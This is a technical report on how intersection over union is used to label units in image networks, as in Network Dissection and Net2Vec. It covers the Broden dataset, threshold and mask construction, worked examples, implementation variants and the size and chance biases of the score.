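# Intersection over union as a score for matching neurons to concepts

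## Units, activation maps and concept masks

Intersection over union (IoU), also known as the Jaccard index, measures the overlap between two sets as the number of members they share divided by the number that belong to at least one of them. Researchers use it to match the internal parts of image-recognition networks with words. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) marked the areas of many photographs where each part of a network responded most strongly, then named the part after the concept whose annotated areas overlapped those areas best. A part whose strongest responses fall on lamps gets the label "lamp". Later work kept the measure, including work that describes a part by a logical formula of several concepts instead of one word. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) reviews these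 methods and finds that most of them test their explanations with IoU or a variant of it. However, IoU may favour concepts that fill much of a picture or appear in a great many pictures, in which case the best-scoring label might not describe the part fairly.

### One photograph, one unit

ResNet-18 is a widely used image network with 18 layers, most of them convolutional. Its input might be a photograph of an airliner on a runway, 224 pixels high and 224 wide. A convolutional layer holds a set of filters, each a small pattern of weights that slides across the layer's input. At every position, the filter multiplies the values beneath it by its weights and adds up the products, so a large sum means that this patch of the input resembles the pattern. The output is a grid with one number per location, called the filter's *activation map* for that image. A filter, together with the channel of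 output it produces, is a *unit*; the literature also uses "neuron" or "filter". The first layer works on pixels, and each later layer works on the activation maps of the layer before it, which is how units in late layers come to respond to complicated things such as wheels or faces.

ResNet-18 has 512 units in its last convolutional layer, and each unit's activation map measures only 7 by 7. To save computation and let each late value draw on a large part of the image, the network moves its window two steps at a time instead of one at five points. Each time, this halves the width and height of the grid, from 224 to 112, 56, 28, 14 and finally 7. The final map is less precise about location because each value stands for 1,024 pixels. *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2014) studied an AlexNet-type network, an older design with five convolutional layers,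 whose last convolutional layer has a larger grid of 13 by 13.

Each number in an activation map can be influenced by an area of the image, called its receptive field, that is much wider than the spacing of the grid. Zhou and colleagues measured this area by covering part of each image with a random patch 11 pixels wide, at about 5,000 positions in turn, and recording how much the unit's activation changed. For the last pooling layer (the step just after the last convolution), the design of the network allows a receptive field 195 pixels wide, but in their network trained on scenes, the area that made a difference averaged about 72 pixels wide. An activation map therefore shows roughly where in the image the unit's pattern appears.

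To compare an activation map with a label, the researcher first converts it to a binary map, called the *neuron mask*. The researcher picks a threshold for the unit and writes 1 at each location where the activation exceeds it and 0 elsewhere. In the original method, only the highest 0.5 per cent of the unit's activations exceed the threshold.

To make the *concept mask* for "airplane" in this photograph, a person traces the outline of the airliner, and each pixel gets a 1 if it is inside the outline and a 0 if it is outside. The same photograph can also have masks for the sky, the runway and the wheels. If an annotator has labeled the whole picture as a scene, such as "runway", the mask for that scene is all ones.

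### The Broden dataset

Masks of this kind take a lot of work to draw, and no single collection was varied enough to cover everything a unit might respond to. Bau, Zhou and colleagues therefore merged several existing collections into Broden, the Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset. According to the slides Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) used to present *Network Dissection*, Broden has 63,305 images and 1,197 concepts. The concepts fall into six categories.

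| Category | Concepts | Source | What a label covers | Average number of images per concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | 468 | ADE20K | whole image | 38 |
| Object | 584 | ADE20K, Pascal-Context | pixels | 491 |
| Part | 234 | ADE20K, Pascal-Part | pixels | 854 |
| Material | 32 | OpenSurfaces | pixels | 1,703 |
| Texture | 47 | Describable Textures Dataset | whole image | 140 |
| Colour | 11 | generated by program | pixels | 59,250 |

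The table's rows add up to 1,376, not the stated total of 1,197. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), an extended version of the original paper, repeats both the table and the total. Shares calculated from the rows are therefore approximate.

The last column shows that an average colour appears in 59,250 of the 63,305 images, about 94 per cent, whereas an average scene appears in roughly one image in 1,700. Within the categories, many concepts are much rarer than the average. *Extracting Interpretable Concept-Based Decision Trees from CNNs* (2019) counts 1,189 labels in Broden, but had only around 200 left after excluding every concept with fewer than 1,000 examples.

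Scene and texture labels in Broden don't specify a location within the image, so their masks cover the whole image. Labels for objects, parts and materials include outlines. A program labelled every pixel with one of eleven common colour names, following a study of how people name colours.

To merge the sources, Bau and colleagues combined synonymous labels, ignored positional words such as "left" and "top", barred 29 synonyms that were too general (such as "machine" for "car"), and dropped any label with fewer than ten images. One pixel can carry several labels. In their example, a black pixel that Pascal-Part had labeled "left front cat leg" counts as "cat", "leg" and "black" in Broden. A unit that responds to this pixel overlaps with all three concepts there, and the score determines which one it is matched to.

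The sources also contain labels for different kinds of concepts. Photographs from the textures collection have no object outlines even when they contain objects, so a missing object mask there means only that nobody labeled objects. The scoring procedure therefore has a rule for such images.

Some studies use only part of Broden. In *Detection Accuracy for Evaluating Compositional Explanations of Units*, Makinwa, La Rosa and Capobianco (2021) used only the ADE20K portion, with 22,210 images and, after they removed the rarest labels, 1,093 concepts, none of them a material or a texture. *CE-FAM* (2025), a method that explains a network's decisions through concepts, still uses Broden, with images of 224 by 224 pixels.

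### Labelling units by eye

Before 2017, the usual way to find out what a unit responds to was to run a large set of images through the network, pick out those that activated the unit most, and judge by eye what they had in common.

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues labelled units systematically by showing workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for paid tasks, the 60 images that activated each unit most, cropped to the region responsible. The worker named the common theme in free text ("car", "blue", "vertical lines"), marked the images that did not fit it, and filed the theme under one of six headings, from simple colours and lines to whole scenes. The researchers added three images that plainly did not belong, to catch inattentive workers. A unit passed if more than 75 per cent of its images fitted the worker's theme, and about 60 per cent of units in each layer passed. In the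 last layer of the network trained on scenes, the workers' tags indicated 15 units for buildings, nine for people and six for lamps, although the network had not been trained on object labels.

The result was striking, but it took a lot of manual work. The last layer of that network has 256 units, so at 60 images per unit there are 15,360 images to inspect. Makinwa and colleagues count 2,048 units in the last layer of ResNet-50, which would require 122,880 images for one layer of one network. Anyone who wants to compare a dozen networks, or follow one network through its training, has to repeat the inspection each time. In the extended paper, Zhou and colleagues say that human evaluation does not scale to networks such as ResNet.

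Counting the workers' free-text tags required first mapping them by hand to the category names of an annotated dataset. Where three raters had described the same unit, the extended paper used the most common phrase if they agreed, and otherwise the phrase from the rater who felt most confident.

In *Quantifying Interpretations of Deep Visual Representations*, Zhou, Bau and Torralba also object that pictures of what excites a unit are "rather qualitative", because they suggest a concept without showing how accurately the unit detects it. The pictures therefore give no basis for comparing two units or two networks. The 2017 method addresses both objections by treating each unit as if it were built for segmentation, the standard task of marking which pixels belong to a thing. People draw the concept masks once, and a program can then grade any unit of any convolutional network against all 1,197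 concepts without further human input.

The 2014 study had already reported the Jaccard index for some of its units, to check labels that people had supplied. *Network Dissection* uses the index to choose each unit's label.

### Counting the overlap

Go back to the airliner, and to keep the numbers small, count in cells of the 7 by 7 grid instead of pixels. Suppose that the unit is active in 6 cells, that the airliner occupies 8, and that 4 cells belong to both. The number of cells in at least one of the masks is 6 + 8 − 4 = 10, so the IoU is 4/10, or 0.4. Writing M for the set of active locations and C for the set of locations annotated with the concept:

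IoU = |M ∩ C| / |M ∪ C|

The score is 1 when the two masks coincide and 0 when they have no location in common. The program works at the resolution of the concept masks and adds up the intersection and union counts over the whole dataset before dividing. Most real scores are far below the 0.4 of this invented case. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) singles out unit 150 in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, another standard network, as an airplane detector with an IoU of 0.09.

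One number for the overlap conceals two different ways of missing. The unit may be active on things that are not airplanes, or it may stay inactive on parts of airplanes, and each failure has its own ratio:

- *Activation coverage* = |M ∩ C| / |M|, the share of the unit's active area that lies inside the concept. Here it is 4/6, or 0.67.
- *Concept coverage* = |M ∩ C| / |C|, the share of the concept's area on which the unit is active. Here it is 4/8, or 0.5.

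A person who looks through a unit's top images can estimate how much of the unit's activation falls on the concept, but learns almost nothing about how much of the concept the unit covers, because they don't see the images where the concept appears and the unit is inactive. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) illustrates this with six images: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. An imaginary unit is active only on the first three, so "pet" describes it exactly. The example counts whole images instead of pixels, but the ratios are the same.

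| Proposed label | Activation coverage | Concept coverage | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Activation coverage is the same for "pet" and "animal", since every image that activates the unit shows an animal. Concept coverage is perfect for "dog" and "cat" as well as for "pet". Only IoU ranks "pet" above every other label, at least in a simple case like this one, where a perfect label exists and is on the list.

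A real unit can respond very differently to images of the same object. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020) plots one unit's activations for photographs of Monarch butterflies. The activations spread over the unit's whole range and are exactly zero for 72 of the photographs (5.8 per cent). The paper also finds that people can readily recognise an object in a unit's synthetic "ideal" image even when the unit is not very selective for that object.

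### The same ratios under other names

These two ratios can be called precision and recall. Either mask can be treated as the prediction and the other as the truth, and that choice determines which ratio is which.

If the unit is treated as a detector that predicts where airplanes are, the annotation is the ground truth. Precision is then activation coverage, the share of the unit's detections that are correct, and recall is concept coverage. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues used "precision" in this sense in 2014 for the percentage of a unit's top images that fitted the label. If the label is instead treated as a prediction of when the unit will be active, the unit's behaviour is the ground truth, so activation coverage becomes recall and concept coverage becomes precision. Oikarinen and colleagues adopt this second convention, call the choice arbitrary, and note that it has led to conflicting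 definitions in the literature. A sentence such as "the method has high recall but low precision" can therefore mean opposite things in two papers. IoU does not have this problem, since swapping the two masks leaves it unchanged.

"Detection accuracy" is also easy to misread, because papers define it differently. La Rosa and colleagues use it for concept coverage, counted in pixels, and use "activation coverage" in the sense given above. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) keeps both terms. In the earlier paper by Makinwa and colleagues, detection accuracy is the share of images containing the concept in which the unit's active area overlaps the concept at all. La Rosa and colleagues call this "samples coverage". The two measures can give very different values. A unit that activates on the nose of every airliner and nowhere else on the aircraft scores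 1 when counting images, but perhaps 0.1 when counting pixels.

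## How the score is computed

Network Dissection needs no training, leaves the network unchanged, and runs each image in Broden through it only once. A layer of 256 units and a list of 1,197 concepts give 306,432 scores. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) published their code along with the paper, and estimate that scoring a layer of this size takes about 40 minutes.

### From activations to a neuron mask

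The program first sets the unit's threshold. It pools the unit's activations from every location in every image, which for the 7 by 7 grid of ResNet-18's last convolutional layer means about 3.1 million values. The threshold T is the value that 0.5 per cent of them exceed:

P(a > T) = 0.005

Here a is the unit's activation at a location picked at random from the whole dataset. The activation exceeds the threshold at about 15,500 locations, roughly one for every four images.

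Each unit has a single threshold for all images, so a unit that responds to airplanes might be active at ten locations in a photograph of an airliner and at none in hundreds of photographs of kitchens. The threshold differs between units, so a unit whose activations reach 200 and a unit whose activations never pass 2 have about the same total active area.

The activation map is much coarser than the concept mask, so the program enlarges it by bilinear interpolation. It assigns each grid value to a point in the image and gives every pixel in between an average of the four nearest values, weighting closer values more heavily. A pixel halfway between a 10 and a 20 gets 15. The enlarged map looks smooth but contains no more information about location than the 49 values it came from.

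The program also has to place each grid value in the image. Bau and colleagues put each value at the centre of the unit's receptive field for that location. This differs slightly from stretching the grid evenly over the image. For an AlexNet-type network and an image 227 pixels wide, the formula in their code puts the first of the 13 columns at pixel 17 and the last at pixel 209. Even stretching would put them at about 8 and 218, so the outer columns would be off by about 9 pixels, though the middle column would be in the right place.

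Finally, the program thresholds the enlarged map at T to produce the neuron mask. The paper's formula counts a value equal to T as active, but the code does not. This rarely matters, but it does when a unit's activation is zero at more than 99.5 per cent of locations, which can happen in the many networks that replace negative activations with zero. T is then zero, so the paper's formula would mark every pixel of every image as active.

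### From masks to a label

For one unit and one concept, the program counts the intersection and the union image by image, adds up each count, and divides once at the end. With M(x) for the neuron mask of image x and C(x) for the concept mask:

IoU = Σ |M(x) ∩ C(x)| / Σ |M(x) ∪ C(x)|

The concept with the highest IoU becomes the unit's label. If that IoU exceeds 0.04, Bau and colleagues call the unit a detector for the concept. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) describes this cut-off as surprisingly low. A unit can pass the cut-off for several concepts, but Bau and colleagues use only the top one.

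The measure for a whole layer is its number of *unique detectors*, which is the number of different concepts among its detectors. MIT CSAIL, where the method was developed, lists the results for one layer of 256 units. In that layer, 99 units pass the cut-off but cover only 61 concepts, because several units often share a label. Six are labeled "tree", with IoUs from 0.04 to 0.06. The best "car" unit reaches 0.19.

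### Images without the right kind of label

Nobody outlined objects in Broden's textures collection, so a correct detection of a car in one of those photographs would lower a unit's score. Bau and colleagues therefore add up the counts only over images with at least one label from the concept's category. For "car", the program skips every image without an object label, and for "striped" it skips every image without a texture label.

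Skipping images without object labels can raise the score for an object concept such as "car" but never lower it. The score divides the overlap by the union, which equals the active area plus the concept's area minus the overlap. An image without object labels has no pixels labelled "car", so skipping it leaves the overlap and the concept's area unchanged. It can only remove active pixels, which shrinks the union.

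The effect barely changes colour scores, because every pixel has a colour label, but it can change texture scores a lot. At most 6,580 images, about a tenth of the dataset, have a texture label (47 textures with an average of 140 images each).

A unit's total active area is 0.5 per cent of the area of 63,305 images, or about 317 images' worth. If it is spread evenly, about 33 of the 317 fall on images with texture labels. If 10 of those 33 fall on the 140 images of one texture, the IoU is 10/(33 + 140 − 10), or 0.06, when only images with texture labels are included. When all images are included, it is 10/(317 + 140 − 10), or 0.02. The unit counts as a detector only in the first case, although its behaviour is the same in both.

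A texture therefore has an advantage over a colour when the two compete for the same unit. Some of this advantage is fair, since many photographs outside the textures collection show stripes that nobody labelled. But the unit's score also doesn't fall when it responds to thousands of things in those photographs that have no stripes.

The rule also applies only to whole images. If an annotator outlined one chair in a photograph and left the rest blank, the blank part counts as "not a car", even if it contains a car. Bau and colleagues' code has an option to ignore individual pixels that have no label in the category, but they left it off, commenting that it "does not work that well".

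### A worked example

This example uses three images of 10 by 10 pixels and one unit, whose neuron mask is already at full size. The first image shows a street up close. The second shows a small car in the distance. The third comes from the textures collection and has no object labels. Two objects, "road" and "car", are the candidate matches for the unit.

| Pixels | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 |
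|---|---|---|---|
| Active | 20 | 4 | 12 |
| Labelled "road" | 20 | 6 | no object labels |
| Active and "road" | 14 | 0 | – |
| Labelled "car" | 14 | 4 | no object labels |
| Active and "car" | 4 | 4 | – |

Both concepts are objects, so the program skips image 3. For "road", the union is 20 + 20 − 14 = 26 pixels in image 1 and 4 + 6 − 0 = 10 in image 2. The overlaps add up to 14 and the unions to 36, so the IoU is 14/36, or 0.39. For "car", the overlaps are 4 and 4 and the unions are 30 and 4, so the IoU is 8/34, or 0.24. The unit gets the label "road" because that concept has the higher IoU.

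Including image 3 would add its 12 active pixels to both denominators. The score for "road" would drop to 14/48, or 0.29, and the score for "car" to 8/46, or 0.17.

### Adding up or averaging

A program could also compute an IoU for each image and take the average. In this example, that would change the label.

| Concept | Image 1 | Image 2 | Counts added up, divided once | Average of the two images |
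|---|---|---|---|---|
| road | 14/26 = 0.54 | 0/10 = 0 | 0.39 | 0.27 |
| car | 4/30 = 0.13 | 4/4 = 1 | 0.24 | 0.57 |

The summed score is an average of the per-image scores, weighted by the size of each image's union. For "car", image 1 has a weight of 30 and image 2 a weight of 4, so the unit's perfect score on the distant car has little effect. The summed score depends mostly on images where the concept fills much of the picture, as in close-ups, or where the unit is active over a large area.

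Averaging per-image scores also has problems. An image with neither active pixels nor the concept gives 0/0, so the program needs a special rule for it. An image with active pixels but not the concept scores 0 whether the unit is active on one pixel or a thousand, whereas the summed score is lower for a thousand. For a rare concept, almost every image would score 0 or have no score, so in practice the average has to include only images that contain the concept.

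The average does reveal something that the sum hides. Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, computed both for AlexNet and found that even the best single filter for a concept scored exactly 0 on many of the images containing it, often because no activation in the image passed the threshold. These images still affect the summed score, because the formula in *Net2Vec* includes the concept's area in them in the denominator, although the paper says that the summed score does not consider them. But the sum alone doesn't distinguish a unit that covers a little of every dog from one that covers a few dogs well and misses the rest, since either can produce a low sum.

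*Verification of Size Invariance in DNN Activations using Concept Embeddings* (2021) computes an IoU from the summed counts in each batch of images and averages the results over the batches, so a large object can outweigh only the small objects in its own batch. The paper also warns that the summed score penalises errors on small objects more than errors on large ones. This doesn't contradict the car example, which concerns the weight of each image rather than the effect of a given error. Shifting a perfect mask sideways by 2 pixels lowers the IoU to 0.67 for an object 10 pixels square, but only to 0.90 for one 40 pixels square. A concept whose examples are all small will therefore score badly if the masks are slightly out of place.

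### How implementations differ

Papers that report a Network Dissection score have not always computed it the same way. The best-documented variant is *Net2Vec*, in which Fong and Vedaldi tested whether single filters are enough to represent a concept. They kept the 0.005 activation quantile but used only the 682 Broden concepts that have outlines, which excludes scenes and textures.

| Choice | Network Dissection | *Net2Vec* |
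|---|---|---|
| Order of steps | enlarge the map, then apply the threshold | apply the threshold, then enlarge |
| Position of grid values | centres of receptive fields | no such anchoring |
| Images used to pick the best match | all | training split, with the score reported on a validation split |
| Images in the sums | those with any label in the concept's category | those containing the concept |
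| Direction of the search | best concept for each unit | best unit for each concept |

Fong and Vedaldi list the first three differences and call them minor. The last two follow from their formulas and may well matter more.

The size of an active patch can depend on whether the program enlarges the activation grid before or after applying the threshold. Suppose a single active value on ResNet-18's grid, where each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels, is surrounded by zeros. If the program enlarges first, the patch grows with the strength of the activation, from about 90 pixels at 25 per cent above the threshold to about 630 at twice the threshold and about 1,960 at five times the threshold. If the program applies the threshold first, every active value becomes a 1, and enlarging produces fractions around it that need a second cutoff. A cutoff of one half gives about 630 pixels however strong the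 activation was.

The original order therefore gives strong responses more area. This raises the score when the object is large enough to contain the patch and lowers it when the patch extends past the object's outline. Like Fong and Vedaldi, *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) reverses the order, making the map binary before enlarging it. It keeps the 0.5 per cent threshold and the 0.04 cut-off, although its scores are not interchangeable with the original ones.

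**Position of grid values.** Dropping the anchoring makes the program faster and makes little difference near the middle of the image. At the edge, a 9-pixel error would reduce the IoU of a perfect mask from 1 to 0.63 for an object 40 pixels square. Real masks are much less accurate than a perfect mask, so the average loss is probably smaller. CSAILVision's *NetDissect Lite*, the MIT group's faster version of the program, also enlarges the map by a quicker method. According to its documentation, the results differ slightly from those of the original.

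Network Dissection picks the best-scoring of 1,197 concepts for each unit and reports the score from the same images. The highest of many scores is partly luck, so the reported score tends to be a little too high. Picking the concept on one set of images and scoring it on another removes this bias. The correction should matter most for rare concepts, since a handful of images can easily favour one unit by accident.

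Network Dissection and *Net2Vec* include different images in the sums. If the worked example had a fourth image, a photograph of a dog with 10 active pixels and no car, Network Dissection would include it because "dog" and "car" are both objects. The "car" score would fall from 0.24 to 8/44, or 0.18. The *Net2Vec* formula would leave the image out because it contains no car, and the score would stay at 0.24. An average object in Broden appears in 491 images, less than 1 per cent of the dataset, so the *Net2Vec* formula can leave out most of what a unit responds to. A unit that is active on both cars and dogs could get nearly the same "car" score as one that is active only on cars.

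Network Dissection finds the best concept for every unit, however poor the match, while *Net2Vec* finds the best unit for every concept and never chooses some units. In AlexNet's first layer, about 15 per cent of the filters were each the best match for at least 20 concepts. A unit can therefore be the best available match for "dog" and still match another concept better.

*Net2Vec* reports that a learned weighted combination of a layer's filters marked out concepts better on average than the best single filter. The combination did at least as well as the best single filter for 76 to 92 per cent of concepts, depending on the layer.

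Fong and Vedaldi also found that grid size affects comparisons between networks. GoogLeNet's last layer, which has a 7 by 7 grid, scored worse than VGG-16's, which has a 14 by 14 grid, and they attribute this to the lower resolution. An earlier GoogLeNet layer with a 14 by 14 grid scored better than VGG-16's last layer. The two GoogLeNet layers differ in more than grid size, so this doesn't isolate the effect of resolution, but it suggests caution when using IoU to rank networks with different grid sizes.

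The concept masks can vary too. *Towards Semantic Interpretation of Thoracic Disease and COVID-19 Diagnosis Models* (2021) applies the method to chest X-rays, where the annotation for a disease is sometimes only a rectangle around the affected area. A round patch fills about 79 per cent of the square drawn around it, so a unit that matched the patch exactly would score only about 0.79.

Some later work keeps the activation map at its original size and shrinks the concept masks to fit it. This avoids adding detail that the activation map lacks, but the representation of small objects then depends on a rounding rule. An object 20 pixels square inside one cell of a 7 by 7 grid covers 39 per cent of the cell. If a cell counts as part of the concept only when at least half of it is covered, the object disappears and detecting it doesn't improve the unit's score. If any coverage is enough, the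 object grows to two and a half times its real area, and a unit active only in that cell matches it perfectly.

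## What the overlap formula rewards

Every variant of the score divides a shared area by a combined area, so the score depends only on the area where the unit is active, the area of the concept, and the area where they overlap. Much of how the score treats large and small concepts follows from these three areas and can be worked out without running a network. Unless credited to a source, the derivations and numbers below are this report's own calculations from the formula.

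### Both coverages must be high

Let a be the activation coverage, |M ∩ C| / |M|, and c the concept coverage, |M ∩ C| / |C|. Both fractions have the shared area on top, so turning the IoU upside down splits it into the two:

1/IoU = (|M| + |C| − |M ∩ C|) / |M ∩ C| = 1/a + 1/c − 1

For the airliner on the 7 by 7 grid, a was 4/6 and c was 4/8. Their reciprocals are 1.5 and 2, so the formula gives 1.5 + 2 − 1 = 2.5, and 1/2.5 is 0.4, the same IoU as before.

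Neither 1/a nor 1/c can be less than 1, so the IoU never exceeds the lower of the two coverages. A unit that is active only on dogs, but on just 5 per cent of the dogs' area, scores 0.05. A label that is too narrow lowers a because much of the active area falls outside it, while a label that is too broad lowers c. This is why IoU is among the few measures that pass the two sanity tests Oikarinen and colleagues devised.

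In Network Dissection the two coverages can't vary independently. The shared area equals a × |M| and also c × |C|, so the ratio of the coverages depends only on the ratio of the areas. The threshold fixes the active area at roughly 0.5 per cent of all pixels for every unit. With p for the neuron mask's share of the counted pixels and q for the concept mask's share, c = a × p/q, and

IoU = ap / (p + q − ap)

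For a single concept, q is the same for every unit and p is nearly the same, so ranking units by IoU, activation coverage or concept coverage gives almost the same order. The choice of measure matters when a program picks a label for a unit, because it then compares that unit with concepts of different sizes.

### F1 produces the same ranking

The F1 score, which researchers in medical imaging call the Dice coefficient, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. It is symmetric, so it doesn't matter which coverage goes by which name:

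2/F1 = 1/a + 1/c

Substituting this into the identity above gives 1/IoU = 2/F1 − 1, or

F1 = 2 IoU / (1 + IoU)

F1 rises whenever IoU rises, so the two always rank a unit's candidate concepts in the same order. Oikarinen and colleagues prove this and list the two measures in a single row in one of their comparisons. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a set of recommendations for validating image analysis, says there is no value in combining them and notes that computer vision researchers commonly prefer IoU.

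In relative terms, F1 and IoU differ most at low values, where neuron scores lie. An IoU of 0.04 is equivalent to an F1 of 0.077, so a paper that reports F1 for weakly matching units will show values nearly twice as high as one that reports IoU for the same masks.

IoU and F1 rank concepts in the same order when each score is computed from a single set of counts, but they can rank them differently if a program scores each image separately and averages the results. Suppose one concept has IoUs of 0.5 and 0.5 on two images, and another has 1 and 0.02. The second concept has the higher average IoU (0.51 against 0.50), but the first has the higher average F1 (0.67 against 0.52). Network Dissection adds up the counts across images before it divides, so the two scores would rank its concepts identically.

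In *From Formulas to Protocols*, Pang and Zhao (2026) argue that any formula must be accompanied by a choice of when to combine results across images. They tested this on artificial masks containing one large target, several targets or none. One set of predictions slightly blurred the true masks, and another left out the small targets. When they scored each image separately and averaged the scores, ignoring images where both masks were empty, the blurred predictions scored 0.875 and the incomplete ones 0.689. When they summed the counts across images before computing the score, the results were 0.970 and 0.936. Summing removed most of the penalty for missing small targets because the large targets supplied most of the pixels.

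### Near misses count as misses

The formula uses only areas, so the score doesn't reflect how far a prediction is from its target. Pang and Zhao rearranged blocks of correct and incorrect pixels into four layouts while keeping the counts fixed, and the IoU was 0.275 in all four. In another test, a prediction that missed the target by 3 pixels scored 0, as did one that missed by 24.

This affects thin shapes most. When Pang and Zhao shifted a predicted thin shape sideways by 1 pixel, its IoU fell to 0.5, and a shift of 3 pixels reduced it to 0. Each value in the last layer of ResNet-18 represents an area 32 pixels wide, so a unit that reliably responds to lamp posts will usually produce patches much wider than the posts, and may place them slightly to one side. Its score could be close to that of a unit unrelated to lamp posts.

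### The ceiling set by size

The shared area can't be larger than the smaller mask, and the combined area can't be smaller than the larger mask. Hence

IoU ≤ smaller area / larger area

A unit reaches this ceiling only if one mask lies entirely inside the other.

Programmers who search large collections for similar sets have long used the same bound to save time. *A Method for Finding Similar Documents Relying on Adding Repetition of Symbols* (2017) gives the example of a document represented by 9 items. A longer document can have at most 10 items if it is to reach a Jaccard similarity of 0.9 with the first. *An Efficient Candidate-Free R-S Set Similarity Join Algorithm* (Feng, Jian and colleagues, 2025) uses the bound as a "length filter" to skip pairs of very different sizes without computing their overlap.

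The bound rules out some labels for a neuron in advance. When 0.5 per cent of pixels are active, a concept can reach the detector cut-off of 0.04 only if it covers between 0.02 per cent (0.005 × 0.04) and 12.5 per cent (0.005/0.04) of the counted pixels. Over the whole of Broden, this range is equivalent to the area of about 13 to 7,900 images.

Colours come closest to the upper limit. Every pixel in Broden has one of eleven colour names, so the average colour covers 1/11 of the pixels, or 9.1 per cent, and its IoU can be at most 0.005/0.091, or 0.055. A unit whose active pixels were all of that colour would only just count as a detector. This maximum is higher for less common colours, but a colour that covers more than an eighth of the dataset could not have a detector.

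A scene mask fills its whole image, but the average scene covers little of the dataset because there are 468 scenes. If each image with a scene label has just one, the average scene covers 1/468 of the counted pixels, or 0.21 per cent. This is less than half the active area of a unit, so the average scene's IoU can be at most 0.43. By the same reasoning, the average texture covers 1/47 of the counted pixels, or 2.1 per cent, and its IoU can be at most 0.24. Common scenes may cover many times the average share.

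Two details of the method make these limits approximate. First, the program counts only images with a label in the concept's category. The threshold sets p to 0.5 per cent over all images, but p is higher for a unit that is more active in the counted images and lower for one that is mostly active elsewhere. In the extreme case, a unit's entire active area (about 317 images' worth) would fall on the roughly 6,580 images with texture labels. Then p would be 4.8 per cent for every texture, and the ceiling for the average texture would be 0.44 instead of 0.24. For scenes, with at most 17,784 labelled images, p could rise to 1.8 per cent, raising the upper limit on a concept's area from 12.5 to about 45 per cent.

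The program also enlarges the activation map after setting the threshold, so the active share of the pixels may not be exactly 0.5 per cent. The ceiling still holds if it is calculated from the finished masks.

### Overlap by chance

Two unrelated masks will usually overlap somewhere. If they cover shares p and q of the pixels and are independent, they have pq of the pixels in common on average and together cover p + q − pq. The chance level of the IoU is

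pq / (p + q − pq)

The expected IoU of two random masks equals their expected intersection divided by their expected union, although the average of a ratio is not generally the ratio of the averages. *Jaccard/Tanimoto similarity test and estimation methods* (Chung, Miasojedow and colleagues, 2019) proves this for masks in which each location is filled independently of all others, with probability p in one mask and q in the other. The proof uses only the locations that belong to at least one mask. Each of these belongs to both with probability pq/(p + q − pq), so the expected IoU is this value regardless of how many such locations there are. If both masks are empty, the paper defines IoU as the same value. The paper is about ecology, where IoU measures how often two species occur in the same places.

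Network Dissection's threshold fixes the number of active locations, at least on the original grid, whereas the number varies in that proof. The difference is negligible with so many locations. *LLM Parameters for Math Across Languages* (2026) uses random sets of fixed size to calculate a chance level for overlapping sets of model parameters. It also uses the ratio of the averages as a good approximation for large numbers.

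The table applies both formulas to a unit with p = 0.005. Its last two columns give the activation coverage that the unit needs for an IoU of 0.04, first as a percentage and then as a multiple of q, the coverage expected by chance.

| Concept's area share q | Chance level | Ceiling | Activation coverage needed for 0.04 | Multiple of chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 0.1 | 4.2% | 85 |
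| 0.005 | 0.0025 | 1 | 7.7% | 15 |
| 0.05 | 0.0046 | 0.1 | 42% | 8.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.0050 | 0.01 | out of reach | – |

Chance overlap favours large concepts. A concept that covers half of all pixels has a chance level about eleven times that of one that covers 0.05 per cent. But the chance level never exceeds p, because even a concept that covered every pixel would overlap with only the active area. The advantage is therefore less than 0.005, which is an eighth of the cut-off.

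Chung and colleagues propose a centred index, which is the observed value minus the chance level. For a unit with p = 0.005, this correction would lower every score by at most 0.005, so it could reverse the order of two concepts only if their scores were less than 0.005 apart.

The category rule could raise p, and the chance level with it. But the chance level can't exceed the smaller of p and q, so random overlap alone would produce a detector on average only if both were above 4 per cent. For a texture, p could just reach that level, but the average texture covers only about 2 per cent of the counted pixels.

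The cut-off is harder to meet for large concepts in absolute overlap, but much easier relative to chance. To count as a detector, a unit needs ten times as much of its active area to fall on a concept that covers 5 per cent of the pixels as on one that covers 0.05 per cent. Its overlap must be 8.5 times what chance would produce for the large concept and 85 times for the small one.

Independence is also an unrealistic assumption for photographs, because objects tend to appear in certain places and alongside certain other objects. A unit that is active near the middle of every picture will overlap with whatever people tend to photograph in the middle, and a unit that responds to anything indoors will overlap with lamps, pillows and beds far more than the formula predicts. A score above chance shows that a unit and a concept are related, but not that the concept describes the unit.

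### Translating a score into pixels

When the two masks have the same area, both coverages equal F1. The formula for F1 in terms of IoU then gives the share of a unit's active pixels that lie on the concept.

| IoU | Share of active pixels on the concept, for masks of equal area |
|---|---|
| 0.04 | 7.7% |
| 0.09 | 17% |
| 0.1 | 18% |
| 0.19 | 32% |
| 0.5 | 67% |

The 0.09 row corresponds to the score of VGG-16's airplane detector, and the 0.19 row to that of the best "car" unit in the layer that MIT CSAIL lists. At the cut-off, about twelve of every thirteen active pixels lie outside the concept.

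Combining several concepts in a formula doesn't necessarily raise the score much. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, compared the best possible formulas with those found by a faster, approximate search. Among units where the two formulas differed, the best ones had an average IoU of 0.077 in ResNet-18, 0.049 in AlexNet and 0.041 in DenseNet-161. If the unit's mask and the formula's mask had equal area, these averages would mean that the formula covered 14, 9 and 8 per cent of the unit's active pixels.

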